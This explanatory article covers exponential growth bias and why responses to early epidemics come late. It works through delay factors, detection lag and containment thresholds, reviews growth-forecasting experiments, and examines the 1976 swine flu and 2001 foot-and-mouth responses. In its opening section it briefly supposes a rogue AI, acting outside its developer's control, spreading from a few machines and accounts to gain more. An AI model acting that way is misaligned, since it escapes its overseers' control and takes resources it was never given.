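# Exponential growth bias and delayed responses to early-stage epidemics

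## How exponential growth turns a delay into a larger problem

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows in proportion to its present size, so it doubles in a fixed time whether it stands at ten or at ten million. Money at compound interest grows this way, and an infectious disease roughly does in its first weeks, when almost everyone an infected person meets can still catch it. People tend to underestimate such growth, a tendency that psychologists and economists call exponential growth bias. Governments have often acted late against outbreaks that were still small. The bias is one possible explanation, but poor data, wrong estimates of speed and fear of a false alarm can also delay a response. The same question of what causes a late response arises for a rogue AI, meaning an AI system acting outside the control of its developer or operator and against their intentions. Such a system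 might start with a few machines and accounts and use them to gain more.

What a delay costs in any of these cases depends on a small amount of arithmetic.

### Growth rate, doubling time and reproduction number

Let N be the number of people infected at a given time. If each of them infects others at a steady rate, and recovers or dies at a steady rate, the difference between the two is the growth rate, written r: the proportional increase per unit of time. The lecture notes *Continuous-time population models* set out the standard model for any population, with births and deaths in place of infections and recoveries:

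dN/dt = rN, with the solution N(t) = N₀e^(rt)

Here dN/dt is the change in N per day, N₀ is the starting number and e is about 2.718. At a growth rate of 0.10 per day, an outbreak of 1,000 people adds about 100 a day, and an outbreak of 10,000 adds about 1,000. Setting N(t) equal to 2N₀ gives e^(rt) = 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by r, or about 0.69/r. An outbreak doubles in just under 7 days at a growth rate of 0.10 per day, and in 3 days at 0.23 per day.

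News coverage of epidemics often quotes the reproduction number R instead of r. R is the average number of people one case infects. When R is above 1, r is positive and the outbreak grows. When R is below 1, r is negative and the outbreak shrinks. But R doesn't measure how fast the outbreak grows or shrinks, because it counts infections per case, not per day. The UK government's *The R number in the UK* gives the example of two diseases that both have an R of 2, though an infected person takes days to infect two others with one disease and years with the other. HIV and tuberculosis are real examples of slow-spreading diseases, as Plus magazine's *The growth rate of COVID-19* points out.

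Calculating an epidemic's growth rate, r, from R requires the generation time, the interval between one infection and the infections it leads to. If that interval were always T, R would equal e^(rT), the formula in *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* (2026), and an R of 2 would give a doubling time of T. Real generation times vary from case to case, which changes the result. For the simplest standard epidemic model, Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022), in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, give r = (R − 1)/T, where T is now the mean generation time. An R of 2 and a mean of 4 days then produce a doubling time of 2.8 days instead of 4. Estimates of R from a growth rate are similarly imprecise. In *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) obtained values of R from 2 to 5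 for the same growth rate of 0.25 per day, depending largely on how much transmission they assumed happened before symptoms.

R is still useful, even though the harm from waiting depends on the growth rate, r. An R of 2 means that a response has to prevent more than half of all transmission before the outbreak will shrink, and that holds for any disease in any place. The growth rate alone doesn't give that figure, which is partly why Parag and colleagues recommend using both. Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, call R the strength of an epidemic and r its speed.

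### The delay factor

Suppose a response begins D days later than it could have. Over those days the outbreak grows from N to N × e^(rD). Since r equals ln 2 divided by the doubling time, the multiplier can take a simpler form:

delay factor = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

The delay factor is how many times larger the problem becomes during the delay. It does not depend on the outbreak's size, N, so a week's delay multiplies an outbreak of 10 cases by the same factor as an outbreak of 10,000.

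| Doubling time | Growth rate per day | Delay factor, 7 days | 100 cases become | Delay factor, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.231 | 5.0 | 504 | 25 |
| 7 days | 0.099 | 2.0 | 200 | 4.0 |
| 30 days | 0.023 | 1.2 | 118 | 1.4 |

The harm from a week's delay therefore depends heavily on how fast cases are doubling, and can range from almost none to very large. Each further week multiplies the total again, so with a 3-day doubling time, cases grow 5-fold in one week and 25-fold in two. A mistaken doubling time also puts an error in the exponent. A planner who believes that cases double every 6 days, when they actually double every 3, expects them to grow 2.2-fold in a week, but they grow 5.0-fold. Pellis and colleagues found an error of about that size in the early literature on COVID-19.

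### Detection lag

Decision-makers see N only through reports, which trail it by the detection lag, the time between an infection and its appearance in the data. Where testing happens mostly in hospitals, an infected person has no symptoms for about 5 days, typically takes several more to become ill enough for admission, and then waits for a test result. Across the places and sources that Pellis and colleagues compared, the time from infection to admission was at least 9 days on average everywhere except Singapore, where patients reached hospital sooner.

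An outbreak that doubles every 3 days doubles three times in 9 days, so it is eight times as large as 9-day-old data show. If the data show 100 cases, the current number is 800.

The lag also delays evidence of whether a measure is working. Even if an order ended all transmission overnight, reports would climb for another 9 days, from 100 to about 800, because the people in those reports would already be infected. An official who tries a mild measure and waits for evidence before trying a stronger one may therefore see an eightfold rise before learning that the mild one failed. When officials loosen restrictions, the same lag means that reported cases keep falling for days while new infections build up, which can be falsely reassuring.

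Undercounting is a separate problem from delay and in one respect a milder one, because it hides an outbreak's size but not its speed if the fraction counted stays constant. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* (van Heusden, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) models the reported number as a fixed fraction p of the infections that existed d days earlier. With p constant, the reported number doubles as often as infections do, but the distortion from the lag gets worse the faster the outbreak grows. For hospital occupancy during COVID-19, the paper sets p at 7.3% and d at 14 days. If infections doubled every 3 days, each occupied bed would represent about 350 current infections, compared with about 22 for a 2-day lag and the same p. In the paper's simulations, policies that responded to faster data led to fewer cases and needed lighter restrictions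 on average.

### The containment threshold

So far nothing has pushed back against the growth. Suppose now that health workers can find and isolate c cases a day, and that staff and laboratories put a ceiling on c. Then:

dN/dt = rN − c

An outbreak of N cases adds rN cases a day, and a response of fixed capacity removes c. The outbreak shrinks only while rN is less than c, that is, while N is below the containment threshold, c/r.

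The balance at c/r is unstable. The full solution is N(t) = c/r + (N₀ − c/r)e^(rt), so the gap between the outbreak and the threshold grows exponentially, whether the outbreak starts above or below it. A teaching example in Purdue University's *Solutions of Some Differential Equations* has mice multiplying at a rate of 0.5 per month while owls eat 450 of them a month, which puts the threshold at 900. A population that starts at 850 dies out in just under six months, by which time one that started at 950 would have reached 1,800.

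If a team can isolate 50 cases a day and cases double every 14 days, r is 0.0495 and the team loses control of the outbreak at a threshold of about 1,010 cases. If cases double every 3 days, r is 0.231 and the threshold for the same team is about 216 cases, roughly a fifth as many.

Hiring a second team of 50 doubles both thresholds, to about 2,020 and 433. But an uncontrolled outbreak grows from c/r to 2c/r in one doubling time, so the extra team postpones the last workable starting date by only 14 days in the slow case and 3 days in the fast one. Pellis and colleagues make the same calculation for hospital beds and find that doubling a health system's capacity would have gained 3 days. Even a tenfold increase gains only 3.3 doubling times, or about 10 days in the fast outbreak.

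A detection lag and a threshold are worse together than either is alone. Starting from 10 cases, the slow outbreak takes 93 days to reach its threshold and the fast one takes 13. With a 9-day detection lag, only 27 cases have been reported in the fast outbreak when the true number passes its threshold of 216. An official whose team can handle 50 cases a day could reasonably think the outbreak was manageable.

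A fixed c is a crude assumption, but more detailed simulations produce the same kind of tipping point. *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* (Contreras, Dehning and colleagues, 2021) modelled contact tracing in Germany with a strict daily limit, then added a sudden influx of 4,000 undetected infections. A system that could keep up with 718 newly observed cases a day absorbed the influx, but when the limit was 470, cases exceeded it and the spread sped up. *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing* (Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues, 2021) simulated 10 million people with 1,000 tests a day and varied the value R would have without testing and tracing. When that value was below about 2.5, the outbreak stopped at low numbers, but when it was slightly higher, about half the population was infected. In these larger outbreaks, growth was for a time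 faster than exponential because each untested case had longer to infect others. The paper also found a similar phase in Italy's second wave of COVID-19.

The formula overstates how many cases responders can remove when few are left, because the last cases are the hardest to find. *Using remote sensing data within an optimal spatiotemporal model* (2023), a study of an invasive tree in an Italian national park, rejects constant removal for this reason and uses a removal rate that falls as the target becomes rare. One simple version is cN/(h + N), where h is the number of cases at which the team works at half its capacity. The threshold then drops from c/r to c/r − h. With h at 50, the fast outbreak's threshold falls from 216 to 166. If h is larger than c/r, the team cannot shrink an outbreak of any size.

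### Where the arithmetic stops holding

No outbreak can grow exponentially forever, because it eventually runs out of people to infect. The usual correction, the logistic model, multiplies the growth rate by 1 − N/K, where N is the outbreak's current size and K is its maximum size. The growth rate is still 99% of its original value when N is 1% of K, and it falls to half when N reaches half of K. Saturation therefore makes little difference in the early weeks, when a decision to wait matters most.

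Changes in behaviour are a more serious complication, because they can begin early. People who hear of deaths nearby may stay at home without being ordered to, and governments tighten rules as hospitals fill. van Heusden and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop in which rising numbers lead to restrictions, which then slow the rise. A case forecast that extends today's doubling time over three months will usually be far too high, because it leaves out these reactions. The delay factor is more reliable over a week or two, provided the reaction has not started.

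At the other extreme, when only a few people are infected, an outbreak can die out by chance because some of them infect nobody. The equations above leave this out because they treat N as a continuous quantity. Hartfield and Alizon (2013), in *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology*, give the probability that an outbreak dies out by chance as (1/R)^I, where I is the number of people currently infected. For an R of 2, that is 50% with one case, 3% with five and 0.1% with ten. They estimate that a major outbreak becomes very likely once roughly 5 to 20 people are infected, unless R is close to 1. This threshold is higher when a few people cause most of the infections. If the number of people each case infects varies as much as it did for SARS, a related coronavirus disease that spread in 2003, the threshold is about four times as high.

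Small numbers also make the growth rate hard to measure. The UK government's *Government publishes changes to growth rates and R value* warns that estimates of R and the growth rate become too unreliable to inform policy when few people are infected. So there is a real case for waiting at the very start. At an R of 1.25, an outbreak of three cases will die out without intervention about half the time. An outbreak of thirty almost never will, so well before the fast outbreak reaches 216 cases, the chance that it will die out is no longer a reason to wait.

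### Exponential growth bias

The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman define exponential growth bias as a tendency to "linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively", a definition that Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022) adopt in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*. People underestimate exponential growth, often by treating it as closer to a straight line than it is.

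Suppose an outbreak has 10 cases on day 0 and 20 on day 3. Someone who assumes linear growth expects 30 on day 6, but if cases keep doubling every three days, there will be 40. They could easily attribute the gap of 10 cases to late test results and keep their forecast. By day 21, they expect 80 cases, but there are 1,280. A team that can isolate 50 cases a day falls behind once the outbreak passes about 216 cases, because it is then growing by more than 50 a day. The linear forecast reaches that total on day 62, but the outbreak reaches it on day 13. The bias would matter most in the first days, when the error is still too small to notice and the team could still bring case numbers down.

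## 1975 to 2019: experiments on how people judge compound growth

### The 1975 experiment

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published what was probably the first experiment on how people judge exponential growth. They showed people a short series of numbers, one for each year, and asked them to continue it by intuition. A typical series was 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and people had to estimate the number five years after the last one if nothing stopped the growth.

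The series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 is the powers of e from e¹ to e⁵, rounded to the nearest whole number, so it grows about 2.7-fold every year. After five more years it reaches e¹⁰, or about 22,026. Timmers and Wagenaar gave that figure as the best prediction in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), and expected many of their readers to find it hard to believe.

The legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022) report in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* that 90% of the subjects in 1975 gave answers below half of the correct value, and two-thirds gave answers below a tenth of it. For the series above, those thresholds are about 11,000 and 2,200.

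Going from 148 to 22,026 in this task takes 7.2 doublings. An outbreak that doubles every 3 days grows that much in about 22 days, so the task is roughly the forecast an official would need to make three weeks ahead.

Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted a simple model to the answers. In the model, when a series with growth rate b multiplies by e^b each year, people continue it with a different multiplier, αe^(βb). β is the share of the growth rate that a person takes into account, and α is the person's general willingness to name large numbers, whatever the growth rate. Both equal 1 for a perfect forecaster. Timmers and Wagenaar report that, for most subjects, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw a graph.

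In the series above, b is 1. A person with a β of 0.2 and an α of 1 multiplies by e^0.2, or 1.22, each year instead of by 2.72. Their forecast for five years ahead is about 400, which accounts for only one year of the actual growth. With a β of 0.04, the forecast is about 180. Raising α to 1.2 lifts the forecast of 400 to about 1,000, still less than a twentieth of the correct value.

Subjects differed mainly in α. Experience with growth processes mostly raised α and had little effect on β, so experienced people gave larger estimates but were not much better at telling fast growth from slow. For outbreaks that would be a serious weakness, because the harm from waiting depends on the doubling time. Someone with a β of 0.2 and an α of 1 would expect cases to grow 1.4-fold in a week if they doubled every 3 days and 1.1-fold if they doubled every 7. Cases would actually grow 5.0-fold and 2.0-fold.

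### Attempts to make growth easier to see

Timmers and Wagenaar used falling series instead of rising ones. Many growing quantities have a shrinking counterpart. As a population grows, the land per person falls, and as crime rises, the average time between crimes gets shorter. The series 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403 changes at the same rate as the rising one, and its value five years later is 3. Thirty-five students at Utrecht worked through 21 falling series, with 30 seconds for each and instructions not to use formal mathematics.

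Their forecasts were much better. The best quarter of the students who had to forecast a value got it right, and the median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, depending on the starting number. For a series that changes at a rate of 0.9 per year, the median student's five-year forecast was about 3 times too high if the series falls, whereas a β of 0.2 makes the forecast about 37 times too low if it rises.

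Other students in the same experiment were asked when the series would fall to a certain level. The correct answer was always 1980, and even the third-quartile answers were between 1980 and 1982. An outbreak team similarly needs to know when cases will pass the containment threshold, though the experiment tested only falling series.

Part of the improvement may come from the task itself. A falling series can't go below zero, and most of the fall has already happened in the numbers shown, which leaves little room for a huge error. Timmers and Wagenaar make the same point, and compare the rising task to asking people to lift 1,000 kilograms, which can't show who is stronger because everyone fails.

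The benefit was smaller with graphs. Twenty-seven students looked at 72 graphs, each with one rising and one falling curve, and judged which curve would reach the edge of the graph first. The two curves always reached it at the same moment, but the students chose the falling one 67% of the time. They favored the falling curve only when the curves were steep.

In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers tested whether more data improved the forecasts of 128 psychology students at Leiden. All the students saw the same underlying curves, but some saw three points on each, some five and some seven. The students who saw the fewest points did best. For the curve that runs from 3 to 148, the correct answer was about 8,100, but the lines fitted to the students' answers give typical forecasts of about 780 with three points,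 440 with five and 320 with seven.

Wagenaar and Timmers suspected that people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring numbers, which get smaller as the points move closer together. But the fitted values of β were close to zero in all three groups, so showing fewer points had not made people more sensitive to the growth rate. Instead, large jumps made students feel that the answer would be large. If this carries over to epidemics, people would make lower forecasts from a chart of daily figures than from a chart of weekly figures for the same outbreak.

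The two researchers found the same pattern when people watched growth instead of reading numbers. In their 1979 paper, they used duckweed gradually covering a pond, a common illustration of exponential growth because the plant seems harmless for so long. If duckweed doubles daily and fills the pond on day 30, it covers half the pond on day 29 and about 3% on day 25.

Living with rapid growth seems to make people somewhat better at estimating it. In 1983 the psychologist Gideon Keren asked people in Canada and in Israel, where inflation had been far higher, to estimate a product's future price from a given inflation rate. Both groups guessed too low, but the Israelis' error was significantly smaller. The difference appeared again after Israel changed its currency, which is weak evidence against the idea that the Israelis did better only because they were used to large prices.

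### Two explanations of the error

These researchers disagreed about how people arrive at their forecasts. Wagenaar and his colleagues thought that people recognise exponential growth but misjudge its rate. They pointed out that subjects who forecast one year at a time used the same low multiplier at each step as subjects who forecast the whole period at once. Gregory Jones argued instead that people fit a polynomial, a curve built from powers such as x² and x³, which eventually grows more slowly than any exponential. Keren sided with Wagenaar, though mainly to defend the comparison between countries.

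The 1978 experiment partly tested Jones's theory. The simplest polynomial through three points of the curve gives a forecast of 737, close to the forecasts of students who were given three points. With five points the polynomial gives 2,625, and with seven it gives 4,035. Jones's theory therefore implies that forecasts should rise when people are given more points, but the students' forecasts fell.

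The disagreement affects which remedies are likely to work. Telling people the correct growth rate or doubling time should fix most of the error if they understand compounding and only misread the rate, but it won't help much if they don't compound at all. Keren's subjects were told the inflation rate and still guessed too low, which suggests that misreading the rate is not the whole problem.

### Hamann's criticism of the 1975 study

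In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls the original experiment seriously flawed and objects that researchers still cite it heavily, and increasingly often. Hamann criticizes later researchers for repeating its errors for decades instead of checking and correcting them, and sees the case as a reminder that even experienced, well-meaning researchers can underestimate exponential growth.

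One weakness of the task is that its five whole numbers don't determine a single correct value, and the claim that 90% of people fell below half the correct value depends on having one. Continuing the growth between the last two numbers, 55 and 148, gives about 20,900. Using the second and third numbers, 7 and 20, gives about 28,200, and using the first two, 3 and 7, gives about 10,200. A person could therefore compound perfectly from the first pair and still answer below half of 22,026.

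The series also does not show that the growth is exponential. A fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through all five numbers and reaches only 4,353 in the tenth year, a fifth of the supposedly correct answer. It is hard to call an answer of 4,353 a mistake when nobody has told the subject what kind of process produced the numbers.

The 90% figure is therefore less reliable than it looks. The finding that two-thirds of subjects answered below a tenth of the correct value is more reliable. For this series, a tenth is about 2,200, and every calculation above gives a far higher number. The comparison between three, five and seven points also remains valid, since the groups faced the same curves and any error in the correct value applies to all of them. But the exact values of β are not very reliable, because they measure people's distance from one particular answer to an ambiguous question.

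Experiments that state the growth rate, as Keren's did, provide better evidence because only one answer is correct. The blog post *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?* quotes another, from the *Journal of Economic Psychology*, in which people estimated the cumulative effect of annual economic growth. The correct answer was an increase of 238.64%, which is what 5% a year produces over 25 years. Between 88.9% and 92.1% of participants guessed too low, and only 10 to 15% guessed between half and double the true value. The total growth was less than two doublings, so people can misjudge compound growth even without an extreme rate or a trick series.

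### Savings and debt

Economists took up the subject because compound interest makes debts and savings grow exponentially. In 2009 Stango and Zinman used a question about loan interest from US household surveys in 1977 and 1983 as a rough measure of the bias. People who made larger errors had more short-term debt relative to their income, saved less, owned fewer stocks and had lower net worth. Their long-term debt was no different, as Stango and Zinman had predicted from their model.

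A 2011 study found that when US law required lenders to disclose a loan's annual percentage rate, and the authorities enforced the requirement, there was a smaller gap between the interest rates that the most and least biased borrowers paid. Disclosure gave borrowers a figure they could compare without calculating anything, even though it did not teach them how to compound interest.

However, someone could get a single survey question wrong for reasons unrelated to compounding. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, point out that nobody paid respondents for a correct answer, that the answer depends partly on what people believe about typical interest rates, and that reaching it takes several steps of arithmetic.

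Their own study, published in 2016, used ten questions and a representative sample of the US population. Participants judged the relative value of two financial assets and earned money for accuracy. They answered online and could use a financial calculator or ask a friend. This design avoids two of the main objections to the Dutch experiments, which gave students 20 or 30 seconds and, in the 1977 study, told them not to calculate.

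Levy and Tasoff describe each person with one number, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Call it a. For a sum that grows at a constant rate i for T periods, the person believes that one dollar becomes:

(1 + ai)^T + (1 − a)iT

The formula works as if part of the interest were reinvested and the rest were set aside, earning nothing. When a is 1, the second term disappears and the forecast is correct. When a is 0, the person adds the same amount of interest every period, so the forecast is a straight line.

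About one-third of the sample had an a of 0, meaning that, as far as the questions could show, they ignored compounding altogether. The median was 0.6, and 96% were below 1. The 96% figure is less informative than the one-third because it includes people who were only slightly below 1, and Levy and Tasoff found considerable measurement error in a. Neither age nor education was correlated with a.

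Going from full bias to full accuracy on the measure was also associated with 55 to 90% more accumulated assets, after controlling for income, education and age. This doesn't prove that the bias made people poorer, because people who save a lot may learn about interest by doing so, and careless people may do badly both on the questions and with money. Participants also failed to add correctly. When an account received regular payments, a third of the answers were less than the sum of the payments. A study that did not separate out this error would have counted it as exponential growth bias.

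### Three models of the same outbreak

By 2019 researchers had three formal models of the bias, which Schonger and Sele (2021) compare in *Intuition and exponential growth*. All three are "as-if" models, meaning they are meant to predict what people believe without describing how they calculate it. The models are easiest to compare using the outbreak from the previous section, which starts at 10 cases and doubles every 3 days. Let n be the number of 3-day periods elapsed.

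For 10 cases that double each period, Wagenaar and Sagaria's model gives a forecast of 10 × α × 2^(βn) after n periods. Stango and Zinman's version is the same model with α set to 1 and β written as 1 − θ, where θ is the share of the growth that a person overlooks. Levy and Tasoff's formula applies with i equal to 1, since cases grow by 100% in each period.

| Forecast | Day 3 | Day 9 | Day 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
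| True number of cases | 20 | 80 | 1,280 |
| Wagenaar and Sagaria, α = 1 and β = 0.2 | 11 | 15 | 26 |
| Stango and Zinman, θ = 0.3 | 16 | 43 | 299 |
| Levy and Tasoff, a = 0.6 | 20 | 53 | 296 |
| Levy and Tasoff, a = 0 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

The value θ = 0.3 was chosen to bring the day-21 forecast close to that of Levy and Tasoff's median person. The two models then differ mostly at the start. Stango and Zinman's forecaster is already wrong on day 3, before any compounding, whereas Levy and Tasoff's is exactly right. In Levy and Tasoff's sample, three-quarters of people got the one-period question right, which is a good reason to prefer their formula when people know the growth rate.

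With a β of 0.2, the older model predicts 26 cases on day 21, fewer than a straight line would. The model describes students who had half a minute to work out the rate from a list of numbers, so it underestimates growth more than a person who merely forgets to compound. An official with a table of daily case counts also has to estimate the rate and then compound it, and could make errors in both steps.

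In Levy and Tasoff's model, the forecast depends, awkwardly, on the length of the periods into which time is divided. If the same outbreak is described as growing by 26% a day, the median person's forecast for day 21 falls from 296 to 232, and the fully biased person's falls from 80 to 65, because shorter periods mean more rounds of compounding to overlook. The 1978 experiment also gives some support, for a different reason, to the idea that daily figures make growth look slower.

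The evidence on shrinking quantities is less consistent. Levy and Tasoff's formula implies that people will underestimate how much remains of something that loses a fixed percentage each period, and their data fit this prediction. But in the 1977 experiment, the median student overestimated how much would remain when the decline was steep. The tasks differed, since one group knew the rate and the other had to infer it. Still, the bias is not a firm basis for predicting how people would judge a shrinking outbreak.

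### Whether people know that they err

A bias does less damage if people know they have it, because they can then look for help. In a laboratory experiment published in 2017, the same two economists found that participants were overconfident about their answers to questions on exponential growth and about how well they would do with a spreadsheet. This could explain why so few people pay for tools or advice that would correct the error, since the people who need help most don't think they need it.

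Participants in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) also overestimated the accuracy of their intuition, yet on average they offered more for the use of a calculator than it was worth to them, which at first seems to conflict with the previous finding. The amount they offered was hardly related to how much the calculator would help them.

People go wrong in these tasks for two reasons. Few can work out 1.05 to the power of 25 in their heads, which a calculator solves. They can also misunderstand compound growth, which a calculator doesn't fix. A person who thinks that 5% a year for 25 years means 125% will enter 5 times 25 and still get the wrong answer. Cordes and colleagues conclude that people don't really understand how the two problems combine to produce their errors. So they buy the calculator when it can't help them, and presumably pass it up in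 some cases where it could.

That fits the result from the representative sample, where people could use a calculator and a third of them still forecast in a straight line. General education doesn't seem to reliably protect against the bias either. Berg and colleagues note that it occurs even among people with advanced training in mathematics.

Better graphs have had mixed results. A simple graphical aid made no difference in Levy and Tasoff's study. More recently, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues compared ordinary graphs with graphs on a logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth appears as a straight line. According to the editorial *Highlights in psychology*, people made more mistakes in describing the logarithmic graphs, but misjudged future growth when using the ordinary ones. A brief mathematics lesson reduced both problems.

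### From a wrong forecast to a late response

In the earlier example, the response team lost control of the outbreak on day 13. A person with the median accuracy of 0.6 would expect that to happen on about day 19, when there would really be about 800 cases. That six-day delay is serious, but the fully biased third of people would make the straight-line forecast of day 62 and see little reason to hurry. These figures apply a model of savings decisions to an epidemic. None of the experiments up to 2019 tested that application, though later ones used COVID-19 cases.

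A real official would probably do better than the subjects in these experiments, who made a forecast and never learned whether it was right. An official receives new figures every day and can notice that last week's forecast was too low, although the detection lag slows that correction. Governments also employ epidemiologists, who calculate growth rates and don't have to rely on intuition. If a minister has a competent forecast and still waits, the cause may be disbelief or the downsides of acting, and researchers can't distinguish these from the bias with an experiment on extrapolation.

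The laboratory task was also easier than real forecasting in other ways. The series were smooth, with no missing reports and no changes in testing. Students in the 1978 experiment were told to assume that the process would continue uninhibited, so they did not have to judge whether people would change their behaviour or whether growth would reach a limit. An official who gives a low forecast may expect growth to slow for one of these reasons rather than be making a mathematical mistake.

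The experiments also measured beliefs much more than actions. Nobody in the Dutch studies had to choose between an expensive measure now and a larger problem later. The household studies come closest to measuring actions, since people had actually borrowed or saved money, but they show correlations across individuals who were deciding for themselves. Governments decide through committees whose members may differ in how well they forecast, and none of these studies tested whether the accurate forecasters would persuade the rest.

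## Outbreaks before COVID-19: what early and late action did

In the experiments on compound growth, people made forecasts and lost little or nothing if they were wrong. Officials facing an outbreak can lose heavily by acting late, but they can also lose by acting early against a disease that then fails to spread, as the United States did in 1976.

### Swine flu in 1976

On 3 February 1976, New Jersey's health department sent the Center for Disease Control (CDC) virus samples from sick army recruits at Fort Dix. Samples sent a week later contained a swine influenza virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Sencer and Millar (2006) describe the response in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*; David Sencer was the CDC's director at the time. Blood tests showed that the virus had spread from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits. The illness was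 mostly mild, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, and a search of the surrounding communities found only that winter's seasonal influenza.

An advisory committee met on 10 March and judged a pandemic possible. Nobody under 50 had antibodies to the strain, and for once there was time to make a vaccine before the next winter. The decision was urgent because manufacturers, who grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the coming season's supply and were about to slaughter the roosters. That would have halted production for several months. On 13 March Sencer recommended making enough vaccine for the whole population. President Gerald Ford announced the programme that month, and Congress approved about $137 million for it.

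Vaccination began on 1 October. By 16 December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and nobody had found any further spread of swine flu. Doctors were also reporting what appeared to be more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme that day and never restarted it as a mass campaign.

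The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg to review what had happened. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their 1978 report, they conclude that "in the absence of manifest danger, all-out action was a mistake." They would still have made the vaccine, but they criticized Sencer for tying the decision to manufacture it to the decision to vaccinate. Only manufacturing was urgent, because of the roosters. The government could have stockpiled the vaccine and announced a trigger for using it, such as a second outbreak of a given size. One member of the advisory committee had argued for a stockpile at the time.

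Whether a trigger would have worked depends on how fast the disease would have spread. Leading sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if swine flu had reappeared. In 60 days, an outbreak would grow about 380-fold if cases doubled every 7 days. If they doubled every 3 days, there would be 20 doublings, and in practice most of the epidemic would be over before the vaccine had done much good. Sencer and Millar explain that health officials feared this. They also mention that in 1918 the first outbreak came in April, but widespread outbreaks did not follow until late summer. A repeat of that pattern would have left time for a trigger, but it also meant that a quiet spring did not prove that the danger had passed.

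The review traces much of the trouble to how the committee reasoned about a false alarm. One participant described its logic as a table with four cells, one for each combination of pandemic or no pandemic and programme or no programme. Avoidable harm appeared only in the cell for a pandemic without a programme. Let p be the probability of a pandemic, L the harm that vaccination would prevent if one came, and C the total harm and expense of vaccinating. Vaccination is worthwhile when pL is greater than C. The table sets C at zero, which makes vaccination worthwhile whenever p is above zero.

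Sencer's memorandum described the possibility as strong but its probability as unknown, so Ford had no estimate to revise as months passed without a second outbreak. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking, before any such decision, what evidence would change the plan and what the new plan would be.

C was greater than zero. The review puts the risk from Guillain-Barré syndrome at about one death per two million people vaccinated, which implies roughly 20 deaths. It gives more weight to the CDC's reputation. Until then, the CDC had been one of the few federal agencies that reporters still trusted. Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse it of crying "wolf" the next time it warned of something new, and thought this could lead to deaths if the warning was right.

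Sencer and Millar reply that the money was trivial beside the cost of a pandemic, and that "it is better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction" when lives are at stake. Califano had dismissed Sencer in February 1977, so this is partly a self-defence, but the arithmetic partly supports it. If p is 5% and L is more than 20 times C, vaccinating is the right decision, even though 19 out of 20 such programmes will not be followed by a pandemic, as in 1976. An agency that follows a sound policy on rare threats will therefore usually look foolish. If people comply less after each false alarm, L shrinks for the next one, which is a reason to ask for more evidence before an expensive response.

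The episode is less informative about an outbreak that is already growing. An outbreak normally becomes unlikely to die out by chance once it reaches 5 to 20 infections, and Fort Dix had far more. Even with only 50 people infected at once and an R of 1.1, the chance of the outbreak dying out would have been below 1%, so R was probably below 1 outside the crowded barracks. Officials had good reason to wait for a sign of spread elsewhere, but they would have lost that reason if they had seen one.

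### Foot-and-mouth disease in 2001

In 2001, British officials waited three days after confirming foot-and-mouth disease to ban livestock movements nationwide, and the delay proved expensive. The disease is a highly contagious viral infection of cattle, sheep and pigs. Vets suspected it at an abattoir in Essex on 19 February, and a laboratory confirmed it the next day. The government banned livestock movements around the abattoir and its supplier farms on 21 February, and throughout the country on 23 February. The epidemic lasted 32 weeks and spread to more than 2,000 premises. According to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002), it cost the public sector over £3 billion and the private sector over £5 billion, and led to the slaughter of more than six million animals.

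The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told a parliamentary committee how much smaller the epidemic would have been if the ban had come three days earlier, on 20 February, but two accounts of his testimony differ. The *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001 Inquiry Report*, from an official inquiry under Iain Anderson, quotes him as saying that the epidemic would have been between one-third and one-half of its actual size. The Independent's *Faster response could have cut farm virus in half* reports that it would have been one-third or one-half smaller. For an epidemic of 2,000 premises, the first version leaves about 670 to 1,000 and the second leaves 1,000 to 1,330, so the two agree only on a halving.

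Woolhouse also helped develop a method for making such estimates. In *The construction and analysis of epidemic trees*, Haydon, Chase-Topping and colleagues (2003) used the detailed records of the epidemic to work out which farm had probably infected which, and joined the links into a family tree. To estimate the effect of a stricter measure, they removed the infections it might have prevented and every later infection descending from them. The farms left on the tree are those estimated to have become infected even with the stricter measure.

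This method improves on multiplying by a delay factor because it uses the actual chain of infections and needs no assumed growth rate. The records don't always identify the true source, so the researchers repeated the calculation many times with resampled data and found the results fairly stable. Pruning can still overestimate the benefit, because a farm removed from the tree might have caught the disease from a different neighbour. It can also underestimate the benefit, because it doesn't account for the vets a smaller epidemic would have freed to deal with the remaining farms.

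A doubling time of three days would produce a halving over three days, and the case counts fit it surprisingly well. The inquiry reports that the epidemic reached 16 cases on 27 February and about five times as many by the end of the second week, so cases doubled roughly every three days. But part of that rise came from vets discovering older infections, so the agreement may be partly luck.

Ministers agreed the ban on the morning of 23 February, but it didn't take effect until late that afternoon. Witnesses told the inquiry that animal movements that evening were unprecedented. Government epidemiologists estimated that another 19 farms became infected in the seven hours between the ban being signed and being enforced.

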